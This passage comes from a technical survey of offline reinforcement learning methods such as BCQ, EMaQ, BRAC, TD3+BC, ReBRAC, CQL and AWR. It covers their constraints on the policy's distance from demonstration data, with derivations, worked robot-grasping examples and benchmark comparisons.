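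The KL divergence gives another measure of how far selection moves the policy. From the formula above, the log-ratio of π_n to μ is log n + (n − 1) log F(a). The average of log F(a) under π_n is −1/n, so

KL(π_n‖μ) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 for n = 10. Many papers treat this as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when the same outcome can come up more than once. Take the obstacle that demonstrators passed on the left a third of the time. If the critic prefers left, the best of ten is left unless all ten proposals go right, so the policy goes left 98.3% of the time and the true divergence is 1.00.

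*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n on the divergence in the other direction, from the clone to the policy. For n = 10, this bound is 6.7. It is larger because picking the best of ten almost never selects low-scoring actions, even common ones.

Each of these limits applies to a single decision. The divergences add up over an episode, so 209 steps with ten candidates each allow a total of up to 293. Even with a modest n, the arm can therefore drift into states that no demonstrator reached. None of the limits holds once Φ is above zero, because a shifted proposal can land where the model assigns no probability.

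### BCQ on clean and noisy demonstrations

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated walkers, using the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed and a fourth made of imperfect demonstrations. The fourth contained 100,000 transitions from an expert policy that acted at random 30% of the time and had Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 added to its other actions. They compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN that splits each action coordinate into ten values, and two forms of behavioral cloning.

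BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy on every dataset, and its value estimates stayed stable throughout. On the imperfect demonstrations, it clearly outperformed the noisy expert, while the other methods did poorly. Cloning failed there probably in part because it averages actions. If the random actions average out to zero, a clone trained with a squared-error loss learns actions about 70% as large as the expert's, which may be too weak to keep a walker upright. BCQ can instead discard the random proposals and keep one close to the expert's intended action.

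Ordinary cloning won on the clean expert data. The candidate actions there differed little, so using the critic to select among them and then perturbing them probably added mostly error. In a test on this task, increasing Φ, which loosens the constraint, lowered scores and made the value estimates less stable, which is consistent with this explanation.

BCQ occasionally failed on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, after slight changes to its settings. In these runs, its value estimates became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder had begun to generate actions unlike those in the data.

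### A probability threshold for discrete actions

When there are only a few possible actions, sampling is unnecessary, because a clone can output the probability of each one. For their Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues simplified BCQ to a threshold rule. The policy takes the highest-valued action among those that satisfy

μ(a|s) / max_â μ(â|s) > τ.

A larger τ tightens the constraint. At τ = 0 the rule is Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it leaves only the most common action. The experiments used τ = 0.3. At that setting, if demonstrators choose three actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the cutoff is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, so the rule excludes the third action, however high its estimated value. Because the cutoff is relative to the probability of the most common action, the rule permits more choices in states where demonstrators disagreed.

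The DQN agent that generated the data chose 20% of its actions at random in most episodes and almost none in the rest. Discrete BCQ scored higher than every other offline method tested on all nine games. But on most of them it only matched the same DQN agent playing without these random actions, and Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the method was closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

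The same caution applies to the imperfect demonstrations. In both experiments, a competent policy produced the data and some of the actions were randomly corrupted, so the critic only had to detect isolated bad actions. Human mistakes can be harder to filter out. An operator who misjudges the can's height may make the same error for many consecutive steps and in many demonstrations, and a good model of the data will then generate that error regularly.

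### EMaQ and the quality of the proposals

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the perturbation network and kept only the proposals and the critic. The name stands for expected-max Q-learning, after the target it uses: the reward plus the discounted expected value of the best of N proposals at the next state. (N is BCQ's n.)

With exact tables, repeated updates toward this target converge, for every N, to the true values of the policy that picks the best of N. At N = 1, these are the values of the clone. As N grows, the policy never gets worse, and in the limit it is the best policy within the clone's support. If Δ is the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best supported action and the expected value of the best of N draws, the learned values fall short of that limit by at most γΔ/(1 − γ).

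Suppose that in every state one action is worth 0.1 more than all the others, and the clone proposes that action with probability 0.1. With ten proposals, the chance of never drawing it is about 0.35, so Δ is 0.035 and the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 3.5, which is too loose to be useful in a task whose returns never exceed 1. With 50 proposals, the bound falls to 0.05.

In experiments, five candidates (N = 5) were enough to improve greatly on the clone on most of the locomotion datasets. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, picking the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from 0 to about 2,000. Larger N, up to 400, helped further on some datasets. On data from both a half-trained and a fully trained policy, scores tended to fall as N rose, contrary to the tabular theorem. Ghasemipour and colleagues took this as a sign of remaining errors in the critic.

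They also compared the methods on harder D4RL tasks, where they report normalized scores for each method at its best setting:

| Dataset | Cloning | BCQ | EMaQ | Best N for EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 | 64 |
| Kitchen, partial | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 8 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 52.5 | 65.5 | 70.8 | 8 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 | 100 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze, diverse data | 58.8 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 50 |
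| Pen twirling, cloned data | 24.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 | 128 |

EMaQ leads on five of the six and uses one fewer network. But the best N ranged from 8 to 128, and finding it required test runs in the simulator, which a strictly offline learner could not make. All the methods scored close to zero on the medium and large mazes, although later behavior-regularized methods solve AntMaze most of the time.

The choice of generative model mattered as much as the choice of N. EMaQ's main results use an autoregressive model, which generates the numbers in an action one at a time, each conditioned on those before it. When Ghasemipour and colleagues substituted a variational autoencoder, performance dropped sharply and no longer improved steadily with N, even though the two models performed almost equally well as plain behavior clones.

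A clone's own score is a poor guide to its quality as a source of proposals, because selection can favor rare samples that hardly affect that score. If 1% of a model's proposals fall where no demonstrator acted, the model run alone as a clone takes such an action once in a hundred steps. A critic that overrates those actions will select one in 9.6% of decisions with ten candidates and in 63% with a hundred.

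### Later sample-and-select methods

Recent methods keep EMaQ's structure and improve its parts. Most propose actions with a flow model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. *Value Flows* (2025) takes the best of N proposals in offline training and describes this procedure as an implicit KL constraint. When training continues with new experience, it switches to a separate policy network. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a variant with no trained actor. Its critic models the whole distribution of returns and ranks the proposals by mean return.

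Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, select among short sequences of actions instead of single actions. The policy commits to a sequence of h actions, and the critic scores the sequence as a whole. The critic's target is the discounted sum of the h recorded rewards plus the discounted value of the next sequence. With h = 5, a reward at the end of a 209-step demonstration therefore reaches the first step after about 42 rounds of updates instead of 209.

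Ordinary multi-step targets gain the same speed but are biased, because they credit one action with rewards that also depended on the demonstrator's next few actions, which the new policy might not take. A critic that receives all h actions as input avoids this bias. Action sequences also preserve habits that depend on memory, such as a steady reach in one direction, and they reduce drift from the data for the same number of candidates. When the policy picks the best of ten candidates, making 42 decisions per episode instead of 209 lowers the upper bound on the total KL divergence from 293 to 59.

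*Generative Value Classifier* (October 2026) still takes the best of N proposals from a cloned flow, both to act and to compute targets. For the targets, the current critic selects the proposal and a slowly updated copy of the critic supplies its value. If an action is selected because the current critic overrates it, the copy will often give it a lower value, although the two networks are closely related and share many errors. Such methods require extra computation at run time. This one takes ten steps through the flow network for each proposal, so ten candidates require a hundred evaluations before the arm can move.

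### When a bounded shift leaves the data

BCQ's perturbation network rests on the assumption that a small shift from a plausible action gives another plausible action. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) argue in *RAMAC* that this can fail where the recorded actions occupy a thin or curved region. If they fill a band 0.1 wide, even a proposal in the middle is only 0.05 from the edge, so any Φ above 0.05 allows the network to push every proposal out of the band. Training favors such shifts whenever the critic's estimates keep rising beyond the edge. If the recorded actions form a ring, a shift can also carry a proposal into the empty center.

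The paper's formal result is narrower than this picture. The lemma assumes that the shifted policy has a probability density of at least c over some region outside the data that is within reach of a proposal. It follows almost directly that the policy leaves the data with a probability of at least c times the volume of that region. The lemma does not show that training will move a policy into such a region.

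The experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Fukazawa and colleagues measured how often policies chose an action more than three times the typical distance from the nearest recorded action in similar states. ORAAC, a risk-averse method that shifts its proposals in the same way as BCQ, chose such actions 5.6% to 29.3% of the time on three locomotion tasks. A version with a diffusion model for the proposals chose them more often, 18.5% to 35.4% of the time, so better proposals did not solve the problem. For their own method, which trains a diffusion policy directly with an imitation penalty, the rate was 1.0% to 1.2%.

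They did not test BCQ itself, and ORAAC optimizes the worst outcomes instead of the average, so BCQ may choose actions far from the data at different rates. Such actions also did not always lead to poor returns. On HalfCheetah, 29.3% of ORAAC's actions were far from the data, but it still earned an average return of 796, compared with 917 for the new method.

EMaQ had already offered a way to avoid the problem six years earlier. It never shifts its proposals, so it can choose actions outside the data only through errors in the proposal model. The same is true of the flow-based methods that take the best of N unmodified proposals. Dropping the shift may sometimes reduce performance, as on the pen-twirling data, where BCQ scored 43.8 and EMaQ 27.9.

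## Penalizing distance from the behavior policy

BCQ and EMaQ use the critic to select from a limited set of actions. A penalty method instead allows any action but subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the actor's policy and the behavior policy π_b. The actor's policy then departs from π_b only where the critic's estimated gain exceeds the penalty. Wu and colleagues built a framework called BRAC (behavior-regularized actor-critic) to compare different penalties on equal terms.

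### Actor penalties and value penalties

In BRAC, the actor step maximizes

E_{a∼π}[Q(s,a)] − αD(s),

averaged over the recorded states. D(s) is the distance between π and π_b at state s, measured for instance by a KL divergence or MMD, and α sets the constraint strength. A larger α tightens the constraint.

With an actor penalty, the cost appears only in this step, and the critic learns ordinary values. With a value penalty, the cost also enters the critic's target:

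y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − αD(s′)], where a′ is drawn from π.

Bootstrapping carries these penalties backward, so Q(s,a) estimates the discounted rewards minus the discounted penalties at all later states. A value penalty therefore makes the policy avoid states where it would later have to deviate from the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper can grasp the can by the rim or around the middle, and the demonstrators did each half of the time. The rim grasp is worth 0.50, but ten steps later it requires a wrist movement that makes up only one in a thousand recorded actions at that point, giving a KL divergence of 6.9. The middle grasp is worth 0.45 and requires nothing unusual. An actor penalty penalizes both grasps equally at the moment of choice, so the policy takes the rim. With a value penalty and α = 0.02, the rim grasp is worth only 0.50 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.02 × 6.9 ≈ 0.375, so the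 policy takes the middle. This caution is reasonable because the 0.50 depends on the critic's estimate for a movement that appears in few records.

A value penalty is harder to scale because it adds up over an episode. If a policy's KL divergence from the data is 1.1 throughout a 209-step episode, α = 0.02 subtracts about 1.9 from the value at the start, in a task where no return exceeds 1. As an actor penalty, the same α subtracts 0.022 from the objective for each action. A value penalty also favors short episodes. This helps in Can if success ends the episode, but in Hopper it can favor falling, because a fall also ends the episode.

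### BEAR and KL-control as special cases

BRAC includes several earlier algorithms as special cases. One is BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), which Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, designed as an approximate support constraint. It is an actor penalty with three particular choices:

- The distance is MMD, which BEAR estimates from a handful of actions sampled from the policy and from a clone of the data.
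- The weight α adjusts itself. It rises while the average MMD is above a threshold ε and falls while the MMD is below it, so a smaller ε tightens the constraint.
- The critic's targets mix the lowest and highest of four critics' estimates, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. BCQ does the same with two critics.

KL-control, which Jaques and colleagues applied to offline learning with discrete actions in 2019, uses a value penalty with a fixed α and the divergence KL(π‖π_b). This divergence has two parts:

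KL(π‖π_b) = E_{a∼π}[−log π_b(a|s)] − H(π).

The first part penalizes actions that the demonstrators seldom took. The second rewards the policy's entropy H, a measure of its randomness. Without the first part, the objective is that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm. BCQ also fits the framework, with α = 0 and an actor that can only choose among perturbed proposals.

BRAC can also estimate the distance without a policy cloned from the data. It trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's actions from recorded ones, and uses its outputs to compute the distance. Wu and colleagues estimated a KL divergence this way, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution of actions into the other.

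### What the BRAC experiments found

Wu and colleagues compared these options on four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, they trained a policy with SAC until it reached a moderate score, then recorded five datasets of a million transitions each. One dataset contains only transitions from this policy. The other four also use a noisy version of it, which either takes a random action 10% or 30% of the time or adds Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 or 0.3 to its actions. In each of these four, 40% of the transitions come from the noisy policy, 40% from the original one and 20% from purely random behavior.

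They started from BEAR and changed one design choice at a time. A fixed α did slightly but consistently better than a self-adjusting one. At BEAR's recommended threshold, α kept rising throughout training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the MMD constraint. In practice, BEAR therefore applied a large actor penalty instead of holding the policy at a chosen distance.

Value penalties did slightly better than actor penalties in most cases, regardless of the distance used, but were somewhat more sensitive to their settings. No distance was consistently better or worse than the others. More elaborate critics also brought little benefit. Two critics did almost as well as four, and taking the lower of two estimates usually did slightly better than the weighted mixture.

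One of the best variants, a value penalty with KL(π‖π_b), clearly outperformed BCQ. At test time, each method sampled ten actions and took the one with the highest critic value, a selection step like EMaQ's. All of these scores depend partly on that step, which also affects how far a penalized policy strays from the data.

The differences between variants were small compared with the effect of tuning. For every variant and robot, Wu and colleagues tried six learning rates and five constraint strengths, then kept the combination with the best average score in the simulator. When they reused MMD's best settings for the KL divergence, they wrongly concluded that KL was worse. Like the search for EMaQ's best N, this search needs a simulator. The critic's average Q-value can't replace it, because it was a poor guide to a policy's real performance even when the values stayed within a reasonable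 range.

### Mixed datasets and diverging values

Each of BRAC's datasets came from a single policy plus noise. Wu and colleagues suspected that such noise varies the states more than the actions recorded in any one state, which would explain why the choice of distance hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice matters more when a dataset combines several policies. They compared their method, BRAC+, which uses an actor penalty based on KL(π‖π_b), with a version that uses MMD. The two performed similarly on four of six D4RL datasets. On the HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets that combine a mediocre policy with an expert, the MMD version failed to beat behavior cloning, while the KL version did far better.

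They attribute the failure to actions that lie between two groups of recorded ones. Suppose the demonstrators chose −1 half of the time and 1 the other half. With the kernel k(x,y) = exp(−(x − y)²/8), the squared MMD is 0.20 for a policy that always chooses 1, but only 0.04 for a policy that always chooses 0, an action no demonstrator took. With the narrower kernel exp(−2(x − y)²), the order reverses, with 0.50 for the policy that chooses 1 and 1.23 for the policy that chooses 0. MMD's usefulness therefore depends on whether the kernel width suits the spacing of the demonstrators' actions. KL(π‖π_b) has no such width and heavily penalizes any action that π_b almost never takes, provided that the clone represents both groups.

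BRAC+ also adjusts α to meet a threshold, as BEAR does, but sets the threshold by finding the smallest divergence that its policy network can reach on the dataset and adding some slack. If the threshold were below that minimum, α would keep rising forever. The slack still needs tuning, and Zhang and colleagues use values from 0.2 to 7.0 depending on the dataset. They also start training from the policy closest to the data, because α has difficulty converging from a random start when the data are narrow, as human demonstrations often are.

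The KL constraint on the actor was not enough to keep the critic stable, and the Q-values diverged on three of the six datasets. BRAC+ therefore adds its penalty on steep gradients to the critic's loss:

λ E_{a∼π}[‖∇_a Q(s,a)‖] f(KL(π‖π_b)).

The first factor after λ measures how steeply the critic's estimate changes as the action changes. The function f increases with the divergence between the policy and the data, so the penalty for a steep critic is larger where the policy has moved further from the data. This penalty kept the critic from diverging in the experiments, but it lowered the score in one Hopper test with MMD, apparently because it also suppressed correct generalization.

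On six datasets that mix policies of different quality, BRAC+ averaged 76.3, compared with 46.9 for BEAR and 28 to 29 for the two versions of BRAC. On six datasets that each have a single source, BRAC+ averaged 34.9, hardly better than the 34.0 for BRAC with a value penalty.

### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, saw no fundamental reason to prefer one distance over another and chose the simplest. They started from TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm that improves on DDPG, chiefly by using the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. Their method, TD3+BC, adds the squared error of behavior cloning to the actor step:

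maximize λQ(s,π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²,

averaged over recorded pairs (s,a). This is an actor penalty that needs no clone, because it compares the policy's action directly with the recorded one. Since λ multiplies the critic instead of the penalty, a larger λ loosens the constraint.

The difficulty is that the two terms have unrelated scales. If each action number lies between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4 per number, whereas Q depends on the size of the rewards and may be in the hundreds. Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, had noted BRAC's sensitivity to reward scale and found that its best settings varied widely between environments. TD3+BC therefore sets

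λ = 2.5 / (mean of |Q(s,a)| over the batch),

and treats λ as a constant when it computes gradients.

A single action dimension shows the effect. Suppose the recorded action is 0, the critic's estimate rises by 20 for each unit of action, and the mean |Q| is 100. Then λ = 0.025, and apart from a constant, the actor maximizes

0.025 × 20 × π − π² = 0.5π − π².

The derivative, 0.5 − 2π, is zero at π = 0.25, so the policy moves a quarter of the way from the recorded action to the limit. If λ were 2.5, the objective would be 50π − π², which peaks at π = 25. The policy would then move all the way to the limit of 1, and the imitation term would have almost no effect.

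Multiplying all rewards by ten makes both the slope and the mean |Q| ten times larger, so the optimum stays at 0.25. However, the normalization does not cancel the effect of adding a constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises all values by 100 at γ = 0.99 without changing which policy is best. If all the values in the example were positive, the mean |Q| would double to 200, and the optimum would move to 0.125. How closely TD3+BC imitates the data can therefore depend on whether the reward is 1 for success or −1 for every unfinished step.

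The only other change is to rescale each number in the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, which cover three simulated walkers and five levels of data quality. The training times are for a million steps on one graphics card:

| Method | Total normalized score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| BRAC, actor penalty | 284 | – |
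| Behavior cloning | 595 | – |
| CQL | 764 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 975 | 2 h 12 min |
| TD3+BC | 979 | 39 min |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalizes the critic instead of the actor. Fisher-BRC combines a policy cloned from the data with a learned correction and penalizes the correction's gradients. TD3+BC matched Fisher-BRC's performance and added only seconds to the training time of ordinary TD3.

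BRAC's total comes from earlier papers. It includes scores of 3.8, 6.6 and −0.2 on the three expert datasets, where cloning scored 105.2, 111.5 and 56.0. A strong enough penalty should bring any policy close to the cloned one, so these low scores probably reflect tuning or implementation more than a limit of the approach. The comparison is good evidence that a squared-error penalty can work well on these tasks, but weak evidence that it works better than a KL or MMD penalty.

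Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies trained offline varied much more in performance from one episode to the next than policies trained online. The offline policies' performance also changed markedly between checkpoints late in training. Both problems appeared in every offline method they tested, including TD3+BC, whose policy is deterministic. A robot with a good average score might still fail badly in some episodes, and without test runs nobody could tell which checkpoint to stop at.

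### ReBRAC

TD3+BC did much worse on AntMaze, where the reward comes only at the goal and the robot must combine parts of different recordings. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, improved it by adding a value penalty and several changes to the networks and training. Their method, ReBRAC, gives the two penalties separate weights. The actor maximizes

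Q(s,π(s)) − β₁‖π(s) − a‖²,

with a normalization of Q similar to TD3+BC's, and the critic's target is

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − β₂‖a′ − â′‖²].

Here a′ is the policy's action at the next state and â′ is the action recorded there. Larger β₁ and β₂ tighten the constraint. BRAC used one weight for both terms, although a penalty that accumulates over hundreds of steps may need a different weight from one that is applied once.

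ReBRAC also uses three hidden layers instead of two and applies layer normalization in the critic. On locomotion tasks, it trains on batches of 1,024 transitions instead of 256. On AntMaze, it raises the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value instead of 0.7%.

Tarasov and colleagues tuned ReBRAC and TD3+BC by the same procedure and evaluated each with ten new random seeds. On six AntMaze datasets, ReBRAC averaged 76.8 and TD3+BC averaged 28.7, never reaching the goal in the largest maze. On 18 locomotion datasets, ReBRAC averaged 81.2 and TD3+BC 70.3. With camera images as input, ReBRAC had a smaller lead over behavior cloning, averaging 35.5 to its 30.3, and behavior cloning did better on the humanoid robot. Machines generated all of the data, so these results do not measure how well ReBRAC learns from human demonstrators.

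To find out which changes mattered, Tarasov and colleagues removed them one at a time. These averages come from a separate set of four seeds:

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 |
| No critic penalty (β₂ = 0) | 81.1 | 72.2 |
| One weight for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| No actor penalty (β₁ = 0) | 22.8 | 0.1 |
| No layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| Two hidden layers | 78.5 | 18.1 |
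| Discount of 0.99 | – | 21.0 |
| Tuned TD3+BC | 71.8 | 27.9 |

The critic penalty and the separate weights, which are the changes closest to BRAC, made little difference. The actor penalty was essential, and so was layer normalization, at least on AntMaze. The critic penalty's small effect agrees with the BRAC study, where value penalties had only a slight advantage. If an actor penalty already keeps the policy near the data, the later deviations that a value penalty would penalize are small.

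The changes also depend on one another. Adding a third layer to TD3+BC raised its AntMaze average to 44.1, and adding layer normalization raised it to 35.6. Raising the discount alone lowered it to 17.5. A discount of 0.999 carries information from a distant goal, but it lets a bias in the critic accumulate over about a thousand steps instead of a hundred, so it probably helps only when the critic is stable. Larger batches helped on locomotion but cut ReBRAC's AntMaze average to 41.0. Much of the difference between published penalty methods may therefore come from their networks and training settings rather than their penalties.

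### CQL and penalties on the critic's values

CQL does not measure the distance between the actor and the data. It lowers the critic's estimates for actions that the data do not contain, so that the actor has less reason to choose them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, add a term to the critic's usual loss. In its most common form, the term is a positive weight times

log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − E_{a∼π_b}[Q(s,a)].

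The first part is a smooth version of the maximum estimate over all actions, and minimizing it pushes high estimates down. The second part pushes the estimates for recorded actions up. A larger weight tightens the constraint. CQL can work without a clone of the behavior policy because the second part needs only recorded actions.

The gradient of the term with respect to Q(s,a) is

exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b) − π_b(a|s).

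In the earlier state, where the gripper hovers over the can, the critic assigns values of 0.45 to lowering, 0.10 to closing the fingers and 0.70 to the untried sideways swing. The first part of the gradient gives them shares of 0.33, 0.24 and 0.43. The demonstrators lowered the gripper six times in seven and closed the fingers otherwise, and subtracting these frequencies from the shares gives gradients of −0.52, 0.09 and 0.43. Training therefore raises the estimate for lowering and strongly reduces the one for the swing. It also slightly reduces the estimate for closing the fingers, because the demonstrators chose that action less often than its share. CQL thus responds to how often an action occurs in the data, not only to whether it occurs.

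An actor penalty makes the policy less likely to choose the swing but leaves the critic's estimate at 0.70. CQL lowers that estimate, and the lower value then enters the targets for earlier states. Under suitable conditions, CQL's estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on the true value. The ordinary Bellman loss opposes CQL's penalty on recorded actions, so the penalty's weight has to balance accuracy against caution.

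With continuous actions, CQL has to estimate the sum by sampling many actions at every step. Fujimoto and Gu found that this part alone took 1 hour 29 minutes. They also found that much of CQL's performance depended on implementation changes outside the main idea, such as first training the actor by imitation and selecting the best of several sampled actions at test time. When they removed these changes, performance dropped sharply on many tasks.

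How CQL compares with actor penalties depends on the task. It scored well below TD3+BC in Fujimoto and Gu's locomotion tests. Tarasov and colleagues, however, found CQL slightly ahead of TD3+BC on locomotion, 73.6 to 70.3, and well ahead on AntMaze, 50.6 to 28.7. ReBRAC later averaged 76.8 on AntMaze, which shows that actor penalties were not the main obstacle there.

### When recorded actions are poor

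Penalizing distance from recorded actions limits how good the policy can become. At the best possible action, the critic's slope is zero, but the squared error still pulls the policy toward the recorded action, so the optimum lies elsewhere unless the demonstrator already took the best action. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any finite weight on the critic and illustrates it with a task that has two-dimensional actions. The true value is −‖a‖², so the best action is (0, 0), but the recorded actions center on (2, 2). With a weight λ on the critic, the penalized optimum is 2/(1 + λ) in each coordinate. This is (1, 1) at λ = 1, and no finite λ brings it to (0, 0).

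The paper's remedy, PAR, replaces some of the recorded actions that the actor imitates. In the second half of training, it compares each recorded action with the output of a slowly updated copy of the actor. If the direction toward the copy's action matches the critic's gradient with respect to the action more closely than the direction toward the recorded action does, the actor imitates the copy's action instead. The critic still trains on the original data.

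Repeated replacement could let the policy follow its own errors away from the data. PAR therefore multiplies the imitation loss on each replacement â by

w = exp(−|Q(s,â) − V(s)| / (τσ(s))).

V(s) and σ(s) are estimates of the mean and spread of Q over recorded actions. A larger τ gives unusual replacements more influence. The formula reduces the weight of every action whose estimated value is far from the average, so it also discounts large, real improvements.

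On nine locomotion datasets, PAR raised TD3+BC's average from 75.3 to 87.7. Without the weights w, the average was 74.3, slightly worse than with no replacement, because scores fell on datasets that include expert behavior. Discarding doubtful recorded actions without replacing them gave an average of 78.7. PAR helped much less where TD3+BC had failed. On four AntMaze datasets, the average rose only from 0.2 to 2.0. On two Kitchen datasets, it rose from 0 to 20.0, less than half of plain cloning's score in EMaQ's experiments.

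### When recorded actions conflict

Even when all the demonstrators are good, a squared-error penalty pulls the policy toward the average of their actions. In the obstacle example, demonstrators pass on the left in a third of the records and on the right in the rest. If left is coded as −1 and right as 1, the average action is 0.33.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, replace the mean with a weighted geometric median. This is the point y that minimizes the sum of w‖y − a‖ over the recorded actions a. Because the distances are not squared, distant actions have less influence than they have on a mean. The weights are

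w = 1 / (‖π(s) − a‖² + ε),

so actions near the policy's current choice count more, and the method discards those with very small weights. If the policy currently chooses −0.5, a left-hand record has a weight of about 4 and a right-hand record about 0.44. The left-hand records then outweigh the right-hand ones even though there are half as many, and the target becomes −1. If the policy leans right, the target becomes 1. The demonstrators thus supply the options, and the actor's current preference decides between them.

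In practice, a separate network learns the median, and a squared-error penalty pulls the actor toward that network's output. The definition normalizes the weights over all actions recorded in the same state, but continuous states almost never repeat, so taken literally it would give every action a weight of 1. Any compromise between demonstrators then has to come from the network generalizing across similar states.

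The method had the best score on five of nine locomotion datasets. Its average was 90.3, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC and 90.1 for PRDC, an earlier method that pulls the policy toward nearby recorded actions. Since PRDC scores almost the same but has to search the dataset for these actions during training, the main benefit of the median may be that it avoids this search.

Another approach penalizes some deviations less than others. In *General Flexible 𝑓-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform constraint is too conservative when the demonstrators differ in skill, because it also keeps the policy close to the worst of them. They use ζ, the ratio of how often the policy visits a state and action to how often the dataset does. An f-divergence averages f(ζ) over the data, where f is a convex function that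 is zero at ζ = 1. Their version joins two such functions at a threshold, each with its own weight.

For example, let the penalty be 0.05(ζ − 1)² below ζ = 1 and 0.5(ζ − 1)² above it. Abandoning a recorded behavior entirely incurs a penalty of 0.05, while doing it twice as often as the demonstrators incurs a penalty of 0.5. The policy can therefore drop a poor operator's habits with little penalty, but it is penalized more heavily for relying on rare actions. Wang and colleagues report gains over the underlying algorithms on some datasets where those algorithms fail. They also found that datasets with similar average returns and amounts of exploration can lead to very different results, so these summaries are a poor basis for choosing the two weights.

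In *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to generate several different actions for each state. Training pulls each generated action toward the recorded one and pushes it away from the other generated actions, so that they do not all collapse onto a single point. In the earlier method, DriftQL, the strength of this repulsion depends only on the distance between actions. The new method, VRQL, also makes low-value actions repel more strongly.

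Suppose the recorded action and one generated action are both at 0, and two other generated actions are at −0.5 and 0.5. If repulsion depends only on distance, the outer two actions' pushes on the middle one cancel. If the critic rates the action at 0.5 one typical spread of values above the action at −0.5, VRQL at its unit temperature gives the lower-valued action 73% of the repulsive weight and the higher-valued one 27%. The target for the middle action then shifts by up to 0.23 toward 0.5. The pull toward the recorded action does not change, and the actor also maximizes Q directly, as in TD3+BC. An action that the critic overrates repels its neighbors too weakly, so the critic's mistakes now affect the penalty.

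On 50 OGBench tasks, VRQL averaged 65.6 and DriftQL 53.9. Success rose most, from 25% to 58%, on tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes. Both averages are below ReBRAC-v2's 74.8 on what appear to be the same tasks.

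## Copying the better actions through advantage weighting

The penalty methods follow the critic's gradient, so the actor can learn actions that no demonstrator took. Advantage weighting trains the actor only on recorded actions, using behavior cloning that gives more weight to actions with a higher estimated advantage. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) turned this older idea into a simple deep learning algorithm, AWR.

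### From a KL limit to exponential weights

A new policy's gain in expected return over π_b equals the expected discounted sum of its actions' advantages, calculated as if π_b chose all later actions. This sum is over the states that the new policy visits. An offline learner cannot observe those states, so AWR uses the recorded ones instead. This approximation is accurate only while the two policies are close, which is a reason to limit the KL divergence between them even with a perfect critic.

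For a single state, the problem is to

maximize Σₐ π(a|s)A(s,a), subject to KL(π‖π_b) ≤ ε and Σₐ π(a|s) = 1.

(Peng and colleagues limit the average divergence over states, which leads to the same solution.) The Lagrangian adds a multiplier β for the KL limit and a multiplier ν for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1:

L = Σₐ π(a|s)A(s,a) + β[ε − Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s))] + ν[1 − Σₐ π(a|s)].

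At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) is zero:

A(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)) − β − ν = 0.

Solving for π(a|s) gives

π*(a|s) = π_b(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A larger β tightens the constraint. In principle ε determines β, but Peng and colleagues simply fix β at 0.05.

Suppose the demonstrators take three actions equally often, with advantages of −1, 0 and 1. At β = 1, the exponential weights are 0.37, 1 and 2.72, so the new probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At β = 0.1, the best action has a weight of about 22,000 and a probability above 99.99%. An action that π_b never takes still has zero probability at any β, so the sideways swing is never chosen despite its mistaken value of 0.70.

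BRAC's actor objective with a KL(π‖π_b) penalty has the same ideal solution, with α in place of β, but the two approaches fit a network to it differently.

### Fitting the policy without a behavior model

The formula for π* contains π_b, which nobody knows. AWR avoids the problem by training its network π_θ to minimize KL(π*‖π_θ). The only part of this divergence that depends on the network is the average of −log π_θ(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. An average over π* is the same as a weighted average over π_b, and the dataset already consists of samples from π_b. The training objective is therefore

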